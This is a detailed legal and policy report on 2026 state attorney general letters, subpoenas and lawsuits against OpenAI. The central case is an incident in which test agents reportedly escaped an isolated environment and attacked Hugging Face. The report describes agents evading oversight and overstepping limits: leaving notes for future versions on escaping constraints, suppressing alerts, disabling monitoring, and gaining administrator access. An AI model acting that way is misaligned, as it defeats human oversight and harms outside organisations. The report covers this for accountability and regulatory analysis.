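In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used experimental models without the safeguards its public models have, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The AI agents escaped that environment. For roughly two and a half days, hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed in November. Hugging Face reported on July 16 that an unknown party was attacking it. OpenAI acknowledged within a week that its agents were responsible, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). OpenAI said it had not known it had lost control of the agents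 until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3, describing the attack as an attempt to cheat on a safety evaluation (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They took most of their facts from the press, OpenAI's statements and a technical report in which Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 "attacker actions".

They also accused OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, based on leaks to Reuters. An agent had reportedly left notes explaining how future versions of itself could escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had become disconnected. Four people familiar with the company's training practices said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. The attorneys general could not have learned this from the documents that SB 53 requires OpenAI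 to publish.

The letter lists 11 kinds of material for OpenAI to preserve. Most concern the attack, the models and earlier break-ins, but one covers "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing. That would include any email from an employee asking a manager for closer supervision of the agents. The AGs warned that OpenAI could face spoliation sanctions if it failed to keep such records and litigation followed.

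The wording on employees is firmer than the rest. The AGs "ask" OpenAI to preserve evidence and stop the tests, but they "demand" that no one at the company suffer for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. This demand covers more than the December letter did because it is not limited to one kind of fault. It gives employees no new legal rights, and California did not sign this letter. But the demand might make the company more cautious, because any retaliation would come after 15 AGs had told it they were watching.

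Finally, the AGs asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it showed that it could run them safely. The request is understandable because the test itself caused the harm. But developers also use such tests to learn what their models can do, so a long halt could leave both OpenAI and its regulators less informed about the next model. The condition partly addresses this concern, although the AGs did not explain what evidence would satisfy them.

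In a conciliatory reply, OpenAI called the incident "an important moment for AI safety", according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, and said it took the AGs' questions seriously. It was conducting a review with outside advisers and its own safety committee, and promised to give the AGs a technical report and publish its findings. The reply, as reported, did not include a promise to stop the tests.

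All 15 signers were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The letter had too few signatures to go out in NAAG's name, and it carried the letterhead of Iowa's Department of Justice instead. Some Republican AGs had distrusted NAAG for years. In 2022 eight of them complained to the association about partisanship and its promotion of "suing businesses for profit", according to Regulatory Oversight's *Eight Republican AGs Express Concerns About Perceived Liberal Partisanship at NAAG* (2022).

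Writing outside NAAG lets like-minded states be blunt, but it also lets a company more easily dismiss their letter as politics. Dismissing this letter would have been a mistake, because concern about the attack crossed party lines. In September a bipartisan group of 26 AGs cited the attack in a letter asking Congress for federal oversight of AI safety testing.

### Whether the letters changed the companies

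Meta changed its rules on romantic chats with children before the attorneys general wrote, so their letter cannot have caused the change. In his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Markey of Massachusetts argued that the company had acted only because of Reuters. The leak and the journalist's questions prompted the change.

The first letter's effect on Character.AI is harder to judge. In October 2025, two months after the letter, the company announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots and introduce new age checks. By then it faced other pressure. Families had filed more lawsuits in September, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and a bill introduced in the Senate in October would have banned AI companions for minors.

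The company's earlier behavior suggests that lawsuits mattered more than the joint letters. According to Kentucky's complaint, Character Technologies announced new safety measures on October 22, 2024, the day a family sued over a 14-year-old's suicide, and more in December 2024, days after another family sued. Both announcements came before either joint letter. Even after these changes, researchers in a *60 Minutes* investigation cited by Kentucky could sign in with a false age and click past a suicide help message.

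In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The change came within weeks of the AGs' second letter, but OpenAI probably began the work before then, because it had consulted outside specialists on teenagers' development and safety. AP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported that the AGs of California and Delaware had separately warned OpenAI about ChatGPT and young users in September.

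The best argument for the letters is that they add to a general expectation of enforcement. In Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers from O'Melveny, a firm with a practice in state AG investigations, wrote that some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations. They listed both 2025 letters among the signs of growing scrutiny. The argument is plausible, but this evidence does not separate the effect of a letter from that of a lawsuit or a news story.

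There is less evidence of an effect on OpenAI's testing. After the attack, the company had strong reasons to review its security even without a letter. In October 2026 eight states, six of which had signed the August letter, sued OpenAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, they sought injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until specific safeguards were in place. The states would have had less reason to seek them if OpenAI had already satisfied their concerns.

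### Cheap publicity or a first step

It is easy to be cynical about joint letters because signing one takes an office almost no effort, most AGs must win elections, and each signer can issue a press release about standing up to large technology companies. The Kansas office called its own letter "blistering". NAAG acknowledged that the August 2025 letter proposed no specific enforcement actions and described it as notice that the coalition was being vigilant. The December letter had a deadline, but the AGs did not say what would happen to a company that missed it.

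Investigations and lawsuits followed the letters. Kentucky, which had signed both 2025 letters, sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026, eight days before the deadline set in the December letter. In June, a coalition subpoenaed OpenAI about subjects including "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Alabama sent OpenAI its own subpoena within three weeks of signing the Hugging Face letter (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October lawsuits included allegations about both sycophancy and the Hugging Face attack.

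This reply shows that some signers were serious, but it doesn't show that their letters led to the cases. Kentucky's lawyers were already consulting sources in early November 2025, a month before the second letter, according to footnotes in the state's complaint. Sometimes an investigation comes before a letter. On January 14, 2026, California opened an investigation into sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and 35 AGs wrote to the company about the same problem nine days later.

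A letter may be more useful to a company as a signal of who might sue, but the number of signatures can mislead. By mid-October 2026, nine states were suing OpenAI. Seven of them were among the 44 signers of the August 2025 letter telling the industry to protect children. The 15 signers of the Hugging Face letter, which asked OpenAI to preserve its records, were much closer to going to court. Six of them sued OpenAI within about ten weeks, and Florida had already sued in June. These lawsuits were mostly about other harms, especially to children, so the letter was not a guide to their subject.

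## Joint investigation and the 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI

Attorneys general can ask a company by letter to preserve its internal records, but they usually need a subpoena to read them. OpenAI received at least three subpoenas from states in 2026. New York served one in June on behalf of a coalition, Alabama issued one in August, and California served one on September 30.

### How a joint investigation runs

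The lead states and executive committee typically decide what to ask for, question witnesses and negotiate with the company's lawyers. The other members follow the investigation and decide at the end whether to accept a settlement.

One member issues the subpoena under its own state's law. The others can see the documents if that law allows sharing or the company consents. Companies often have good reason to consent, because handling one negotiation and one set of files costs less than handling dozens. But if the company refuses to comply, the state that served the subpoena has to ask a court to enforce it, and the other members must wait or issue their own subpoenas.

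Once the files arrive, the states can divide them by topic or by employee. One office might read the marketing plans while another reads the safety tests, and an expert hired by one state can explain a test log to all of them. Dividing the work matters most when an insider's report is technical. A common-interest agreement keeps the states' notes confidential.

Investigations can take years, and the deadline for suing may pass before they end. California's Unfair Competition Law generally allows four years. If an employee reported in late 2026 that a company had made a false safety claim in early 2024, California would normally have until early 2028 to sue under that law, and a two-year investigation would end too late. AGs can avoid this with a tolling agreement, a contract under which the time spent investigating does not count toward the deadline. The company signs because the states might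 otherwise sue immediately to protect their claims. The agreement protects only the states it names, so a state that joins later may need its own.

A state that leaves the coalition to sue on its own may not be allowed to use everything it saw as a member, because the company may have agreed to let states share its information only for the joint investigation. An early lawsuit can also make the investigation harder for the remaining states, since a company defending itself in court has less reason to volunteer information.

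### New York's June subpoena

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena for documents on many subjects. The Reuters report *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) lists advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, activities related to minors and seniors, deep learning models, and internal company policies. It cites an unnamed person familiar with the investigation, which the states had not announced.

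Most of these are ordinary consumer protection subjects. The demand for internal policies could matter more to someone worried about catastrophic risk, because it covers policies on pre-release safety testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). The states issued the subpoena a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they could not have been responding to that attack.

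Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A confidential filing lets federal securities regulators review a draft prospectus before investors see it. A source told Reuters that the offering could value the company at up to $1 trillion. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is one millionth of that amount, but an investigation that unsettles investors or delays the sale could cost OpenAI far more.

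The Innovation Attorney argued in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that OpenAI would have to disclose the subpoena in its public prospectus, but saw a bigger risk in an injunction that forced changes to ChatGPT or to how the company trains its models. The states would also be reading internal documents about product decisions while OpenAI was describing the same products to investors. Any contradiction could cause trouble with shareholders as well as with attorneys general. The reports contain no evidence that the states timed the subpoena for this reason.

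OpenAI replied that it took the AGs' concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively" with their offices. It also listed measures it had already taken to protect children, including age prediction, parental tools and a ban on advertising aimed at them (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, Associated Press).

### How many states were involved

The Next Web put the number of attorneys general at 42 and credited The Wall Street Journal with breaking the story. Reuters and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) wrote only of "a coalition", and Condon wrote of "several states". Condon emailed a dozen attorneys general for details but had received no response when the story appeared. OpenAI declined to identify the states.

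The coalition's existence is not in doubt, because OpenAI told Bloomberg it was cooperating with the investigation. The figure of 42 is plausible but unconfirmed. The December 2025 letter also had 42 signers, so the same offices may have gone on to investigate, or someone may have confused the two groups. Even if the figure is right, it may not mean 42 states, since some of the December signers were not states.

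The reports do not establish whether California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was a member of the coalition. An employee who had warned California's attorney general therefore could not have told from the reports whether the coalition was likely to learn of the warning.

### Alabama's August subpoena

Alabama published its subpoena in full. The state signed the Hugging Face letter on August 3, and on August 20 its Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI to produce documents and written answers by September 14. The subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, contains 16 requests covering the attack, the tests that led to it, OpenAI's safety measures, and any other case in which OpenAI's models broke into a computer system.

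Several requests draw on information that was already public. In Request 13, Alabama demanded all materials about agents that left notes for future versions of themselves, quoting a July 24 Reuters story that relied on leaks. This legally binding demand came within four weeks of the story. In their August 3 letter, the 15 AGs had asked OpenAI only to preserve such records.

In Requests 8 and 9, Alabama told OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of "any model testing", and to produce the related documents. These requests have no start date and extend beyond the July attack. The subpoena defines "identify" to include contact details, so Alabama could approach these people as witnesses.

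This could help an employee whose manager ignored their warnings, because OpenAI would have to hand over evidence that it knew about the warnings. It could also do harm, because OpenAI would have to list its internal critics, including people who never intended to involve the government, and an Alabama office would hold a copy under the state's records law. The state could have reduced the danger by asking first for the complaints with names removed, and then for names only where it needed a witness.

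The subpoena also makes it riskier to leave things out. Whoever prepares OpenAI's response must swear that the search was diligent and the answers complete. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. An employee who knows of a missing document could therefore expose a false sworn statement.

The legal basis is less secure. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it was investigating whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. OpenAI could argue that an internal test that ended in an attack on another company was not a trade practice directed at Alabama's consumers. The state would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI had told customers its testing was secure when it was not.

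### California's investigation and the count of incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. In 2025 he had cleared the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The September 30 subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

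In its November 16 complaint, the California Attorney General's office alleged that OpenAI had recently admitted to it during the investigation that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of these incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 27, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28.

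The gap does not prove that OpenAI hid dozens of serious attacks. "Losing control" could include an agent that briefly got around a restriction without harming anyone, and some incidents may have been too recent to publish. OpenAI had also told some of those affected. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that on September 30 the company said it had sent notices to 100 outside organizations. One incident can affect many organizations, so that figure cannot be compared directly with the other two.

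Even so, an investigation can add to what SB 53 requires companies to report. The act defines reportable incidents so narrowly that OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of the 80, but an AG investigating under a general consumer law can ask about all of them.

It is harder to tell how much of this was compelled, because California does not specify whether OpenAI gave the number in answer to a subpoena or in a conversation with the attorney general's office. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California accused it of refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public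 Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

California therefore knew of more than 50 undisclosed incidents but had few details about them. An employee who had worked on the tests could have told the office which ones were serious, when they happened and who knew. California obtained the number in its own investigation and did not need other states to do so.

### What an insider adds to a subpoena

AGs usually write their first subpoena without knowing what records a company keeps or what it calls them. Suppose an employee reports that monitoring failed during a cybersecurity test in March and that managers let the test continue. Without the report, an AG might make the first of these invented requests. With it, the AG could make the second:

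- **Vague:** Produce all documents relating to the monitoring of model tests.
- **Precise:** Produce the fault report opened on March 9 when monitoring stopped, the test log for March 9 to 12, and all messages about the fault between the heads of security and model evaluation on those dates.

The company could answer the vague request with thousands of pages of policies and leave out the fault report, and the AG would not know anything was missing. It could answer the precise request in a day, and would struggle to argue that the request was too burdensome or to claim that it had found nothing.

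To protect the source, the AG could instead request every fault report opened between January and March. If the response omits the one report the AG already knows about, the AG has reason to doubt the rest of it. The office should also keep such a subpoena confidential. Alabama announced its subpoena four days after issuing it, which did little harm because the details came from published sources.

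A subpoena can also help employees who might otherwise share information in ways the law does not protect. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball cites. One said they had been the company's contact for Redwood Research and METR, two outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

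SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so the act's special protections would probably not cover sharing information with them. An AG with the power to take sworn testimony could question current or former employees directly. Someone who answers a lawful subpoena is in a stronger position than someone who volunteers the same information to an outside group, and a nondisclosure agreement is much less likely to block the disclosure.

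### What can go wrong

Attorneys general often ask for too much. Alabama demanded all documents relating to the July attack or the tests behind it (Request 2) and all materials relating to OpenAI's unreleased model (Request 7). The subpoena defines "relating to" as relevant "in any way", so Request 7, read literally, could cover most of the work of building the model. OpenAI could object and spend weeks negotiating a narrower version, or it could comply and send more files than Alabama could read. A coalition has more people to read the files, but its members may also add their own subjects to the request, as the breadth of New York's subpoena suggests.

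Legal privilege can keep some of the most useful documents from investigators. After a serious incident, a company often has its lawyers direct the internal inquiry, which lets it withhold much of their analysis. But it cannot make ordinary test logs privileged by sending copies to a lawyer. Alabama required OpenAI to list the date, author, recipients and subject of each document it withheld, so the state could challenge its privilege claims. An insider can help by identifying listed items that are routine engineering reports. Handing over lawyers' advice is riskier, because a court may order the AG to return it and may even disqualify lawyers who have read it.

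Delay usually favors the company. If it misses a subpoena deadline, the AG generally has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company can appeal. An office outside California may first have to show that its courts have authority over a company based in San Francisco. California sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena and alleged that OpenAI had "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A lawsuit gives the state another way to demand documents, under a judge's supervision, but a large case can take years.

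AGs also rarely discuss open investigations, partly to protect witnesses and partly to avoid accusing a company before they have evidence. An employee who reported a danger may therefore hear nothing for a year and not know whether the office is building a case or has dropped it. Some employees may then go to the press despite the risk.

### The joint investigation in December 2026

Outsiders cannot easily tell what became of the 42-member coalition that New York represented in June. Nine states were suing OpenAI by mid-October, and California sued in November. That is far fewer than 42, so the coalition as a whole does not appear to have gone to court.

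The joint investigation may be continuing despite the lawsuits, because a state can sue and remain a member. The lawsuits also do not show that the investigation succeeded, since the states may have relied on their own inquiries. Alabama and California each issued a subpoena after New York's. If either belonged to the coalition, it evidently found the joint demand insufficient for its purposes. If neither did, OpenAI faced at least three separate investigations, and an insider's report to one might never have reached the others.

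## State lawsuits against OpenAI, filed together and alone

At least eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Florida, Texas and California each sued alone, while eight others filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. An attorney general with an insider's evidence could follow either example or join other states in a single complaint.

### Three ways to sue

| | One joint complaint | Coordinated separate suits | A suit alone |
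|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The states must agree on claims and wording | Each AG runs their own case | The AG decides everything |
| Speed | Slow to file, because every state must approve the text | States can reuse a shared draft, but each court sets its own schedule | Fastest to file |
| Court | Usually federal | Each state's own courts | The state's own courts |
| Evidence | All the states use the same documents and witnesses | States can share evidence if each court's confidentiality orders allow it | The AG has only what the office collects or others agree to share |

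The most obvious federal claim for AGs suing an AI company together is under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, and AGs can enforce it in federal court. Most of the 42 AGs who sued Meta in 2023 filed together and included a COPPA claim. No comparable federal law lets AGs sue a developer for testing dangerous models carelessly, so a coalition that learned of such conduct from an insider would probably have to sue in separate state courts.

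Suing separately keeps one bad ruling from ending every state's case. If a judge in Idaho dismisses Idaho's case, Iowa's continues, although OpenAI will cite the Idaho decision. But states that sue separately cannot freely share evidence. Courts often order both sides to use a company's confidential documents only in the case at hand, so Idaho might not be able to use a test log that Iowa had obtained.

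### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the attack on Hugging Face and before New York served its subpoena. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and Altman. It accuses them of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could give bad medical advice, encourage suicide and help people plan attacks. One example is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how to operate a handgun. Florida had already opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read those chats, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

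*Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, a guide on a class action website, lists ten counts. Four rely on the state's consumer protection statute. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares.

Florida filed in Highlands County, a mostly rural area, noting that ChatGPT had thousands of users there. It also deliberately made it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. The state cites COPPA only as evidence that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law, and expressly disclaims any federal claim.

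Florida wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features to release and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. An employee who saw him overrule the safety staff would be an important witness. An executive who is sued personally cannot treat the lawsuit as only a company expense. But Altman lives in California and can argue that his decisions there do not give a Florida court authority over him.

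Florida is seeking civil penalties, damages, a court order against the practices, and the profits OpenAI made from them, according to PPC Land (2026). It also wants OpenAI to overhaul how it collects data from children under 13. OpenAI replied that it continually updates ChatGPT's training so that the chatbot recognizes distress, calms dangerous conversations and directs users to professional help, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. That reply does not address whether earlier advertising was honest.

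Texas filed a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman in state court in October. It alleged that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their suits together. They share counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Five states filed in the county that contains their capital. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia chose smaller counties, a choice they would not have had in a joint federal case.

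The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when it knew they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of making ChatGPT flattering and humanlike so that people would depend on it. Montana added claims under its privacy law. Idaho blamed the company for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

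The suits also cover AI agents that committed computer crimes or deceived their users, and cite OpenAI's own statements about Hugging Face as evidence. Only Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Iowa had led the August letter to OpenAI, in which 15 AGs complained that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General (2026)). That count gives Iowa a chance to win on testing even if the court rejects its claims about chatbots and children. It is also the part of the October litigation closest to what an employee protected by SB 53 might report.

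The states asked for civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that they also asked for the deletion of user data and restrictions on testing advanced models. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the most ambitious request, which would stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

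An order like that could affect OpenAI far more than any penalty under SB 53. It would also be hard to write, because a court order has to tell a company what it must do, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a model shares human values. A judge would more readily order something an inspector can check, such as working monitors during every cybersecurity test. An insider who knows how the tests run could help an AG decide which requirements to ask for.

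OpenAI answered that its protections for young users were better than those of many competitors. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards, in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". On rogue agents, it said its review had found nothing close to the July attack.

### California's suit over testing

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco on November 16. It did not sue Altman. The October suits are mainly about ChatGPT's users, while California's suit is about how OpenAI tests models that the public has never used.

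The California Attorney General argues that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but ignored its own internal policies. The state alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, missed signs that agents had escaped. It argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of management decisions and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

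The caption of the complaint names two laws, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and California's public nuisance statute. It omits SB 53, even though the act covers OpenAI and the case is about losing control of AI models. The omission fits California's view that the attack did not reach the act's reporting threshold. The state used older, more general laws that let it seek court orders as well as penalties.

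A public nuisance claim helps the state because it does not require proof that OpenAI deceived a customer. Its weaknesses are that the July attack is over and that OpenAI could argue the attack harmed one company, not the public. California argues that the danger continues, citing later discoveries of similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government health records, and of one in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

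*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesman, said that California was singling out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from instructions. If other labs have the same problem, that is a good argument for regulating them too, but it does not excuse OpenAI if its promises were false.

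### What the states took from insiders

Florida relied heavily on people who had worked at OpenAI or served on its board. Its footnotes trace their statements to public sources:

| Insider | What Florida used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist | Memos telling the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" | A deposition transcript posted online |
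| Jan Leike, former head of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly advanced AI | An email to the board saying that safety came third, after revenue and capabilities | The New Yorker |
| Helen Toner, former board member | A statement that Altman withheld information from the board | A podcast |
| Tasha McCauley, former board member | An account of a "toxic culture of lying" | News coverage of court testimony |
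| William Saunders, former member of the superalignment team | A claim that OpenAI put new products and release dates first | Futurism and Newsweek |
| Page Hedley, former ethics adviser | A claim that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested playing world powers off against each other | The New Yorker |
| Steven Adler, former safety researcher | A finding that ChatGPT agreed with one deluded user in 86% of their exchanges | Toronto Life |
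| An unnamed employee | A remark that staff planned the GPT-4o launch party before knowing whether the model was safe | Futurism |

Sutskever's memos and Leike's email were originally confidential, but journalists and lawyers in other cases had already made them public, so Florida could read them, as could any other AG. Florida may also have had private sources that it did not reveal, since an AG who wants to protect an informant would leave them out of a public complaint.

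These statements are enough to start a lawsuit but may not be enough to win one. A court will usually not accept a magazine's quotation as proof that the statement is true, so Florida will need the witness or the original document. An email that Leike sent about his work while OpenAI employed him may count as the company's own statement, which makes it easier to use at trial, but his public criticism as he left may not. An employee who puts a safety concern in writing while still at the company may therefore create better evidence than one who speaks out after resigning.

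Much of the material is also too general. Florida quotes a June 2024 open letter from AI company employees, who wrote that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI staff. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for giving few details but noted that they blamed their confidentiality agreements. Saunders (2024) was somewhat more specific in Senate testimony, saying that the leaders of the superalignment team resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Florida's complaint compares a specific promise with a figure, which makes a far better case than opinions about the company's culture. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, and the state alleges that it provided only 1% to 2%, much of it on the oldest chips.

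According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states' October complaints similarly cite several whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known its products were dangerous and was rushing from one release to the next. The complaints also raise the unfulfilled promise of computing power, an allegation Florida had taken from The New Yorker four months earlier.

California quotes "current and former employees" as warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It says they "have noted" this, which suggests a public statement rather than a confidential report. The warning supports the state's claim that the danger is urgent, but it is a prediction and does not show what OpenAI did in July. For evidence of that, California used the company's own publications and its admission to the state that it had repeatedly lost control of its agents. Boone mentions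 one such publication, in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

This evidence shows that states can bring large cases without an insider's confidential report, and it does not establish that such a report led to a lawsuit. An insider could still supply details missing from the public sources, such as who approved a particular test and what they knew about the monitoring beforehand.

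### Why most states had not sued

New York reportedly represents 42 states, and *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) gives the same figure. Eight coordinated suits are few by comparison, but the investigation was only four months old on October 14. Attorneys general investigated Instagram's effects on children for almost two years before suing Meta. States that are still investigating OpenAI also have a reason to wait, since suing could end the company's voluntary cooperation.

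The eight suits may not have come from New York's investigation. Six of the states had signed the August letter about Hugging Face, and much of what the suits alleged was already public. Even among the letter's signers, a smaller group, eight of 15 had not sued by mid-October. Fox Business lists Alabama, Indiana and Missouri among the signers, and none of them joined the October suits. Alabama had chosen to issue its own subpoena first.

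Seven of the eight AGs who sued on October 14 are Republicans. Arizona's is the only Democrat, so Xinhua's description of the effort as bipartisan is only narrowly true. Party does not fully explain who sued, since most Republican AGs did not take part and California's Democratic AG sued a month later. Earlier cooperation may matter more, because the Republican AGs who had signed the August letter already had partners when they decided to sue. They also filed three weeks before the November 3 election, when several of their offices were on the ballot.

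Some AGs may have preferred to negotiate, since an AG who still believes OpenAI is cooperating has less reason to sue. In September 2025 Bonta, California's AG, said he was "encouraged" after talking to Altman about children's safety, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later he sued over a different problem, after concluding that OpenAI was obstructing his investigation.

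### Outside lawyers and parallel cases

States often hire private law firms for large cases and pay them a share of any money recovered. Critics say this gives the firms a reason to prefer a large payment to a court order that makes a company safer. If the eight states' lawyers have such contracts, they could face the same criticism, especially over Iowa's count on testing, where changing OpenAI's procedures may matter more than damages.

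The reply is that small offices have little choice. In a document about a possible antitrust case, the Iowa Attorney General's office said it expected new and complex claims, evidence from many corporate entities, and "time- and labor-intensive" work. A lawsuit over AI testing would be at least as demanding for an office with a handful of consumer lawyers. An AG can also keep the final decision on any settlement. California lists only its own lawyers on its complaint, but few states have an office that large.

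Outside counsel create another problem for an insider, because a private firm may see the employee's report and may also represent families suing the same company. Before giving the firm the report, an AG should settle who may read it and whether the firm may use it in other cases.

The other common criticism is that parallel suits waste effort and could produce conflicting orders. Florida's case and the eight October cases put many of the same claims before nine state courts. One judge might order OpenAI to delete user data that another state needs as evidence. OpenAI might also settle cheaply with one state and offer the others the same terms. The shared text reduces the risk of conflicting orders, because judges will at least be considering similar requests, and no state has to accept another's settlement.

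Parallel suits also put pressure on OpenAI. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts around 80 injury and state AG lawsuits against the company and argues that its lawyers must be thinking about bankruptcy. Bankruptcy seems remote for a company that Florida says investors valued at more than $850 billion. In bankruptcy, private lawsuits would generally stop. States could usually continue to enforce their laws but would have to wait with other creditors for money, so court orders would be worth more to the public than penalties.

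### OpenAI's defenses

*Eight States Sue OpenAI* predicts that the company will borrow several arguments from Meta. First, OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, so a state cannot punish the company for their content. In May 2025, in a family's suit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. That decision does not bind the state courts. The AGs can also avoid much of the question by focusing on what OpenAI told the public, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. The defense is weakest in California's case, because breaking into a server is not speech.

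A second defense comes from Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. This is why people usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. The defense fits ChatGPT poorly because OpenAI's own model writes the answers. OpenAI could respond that the model draws on other people's text and follows the user's instructions, but it would still have to explain why that makes someone else the author. Section 230 helps even less against claims about OpenAI's own advertising or its security during tests.

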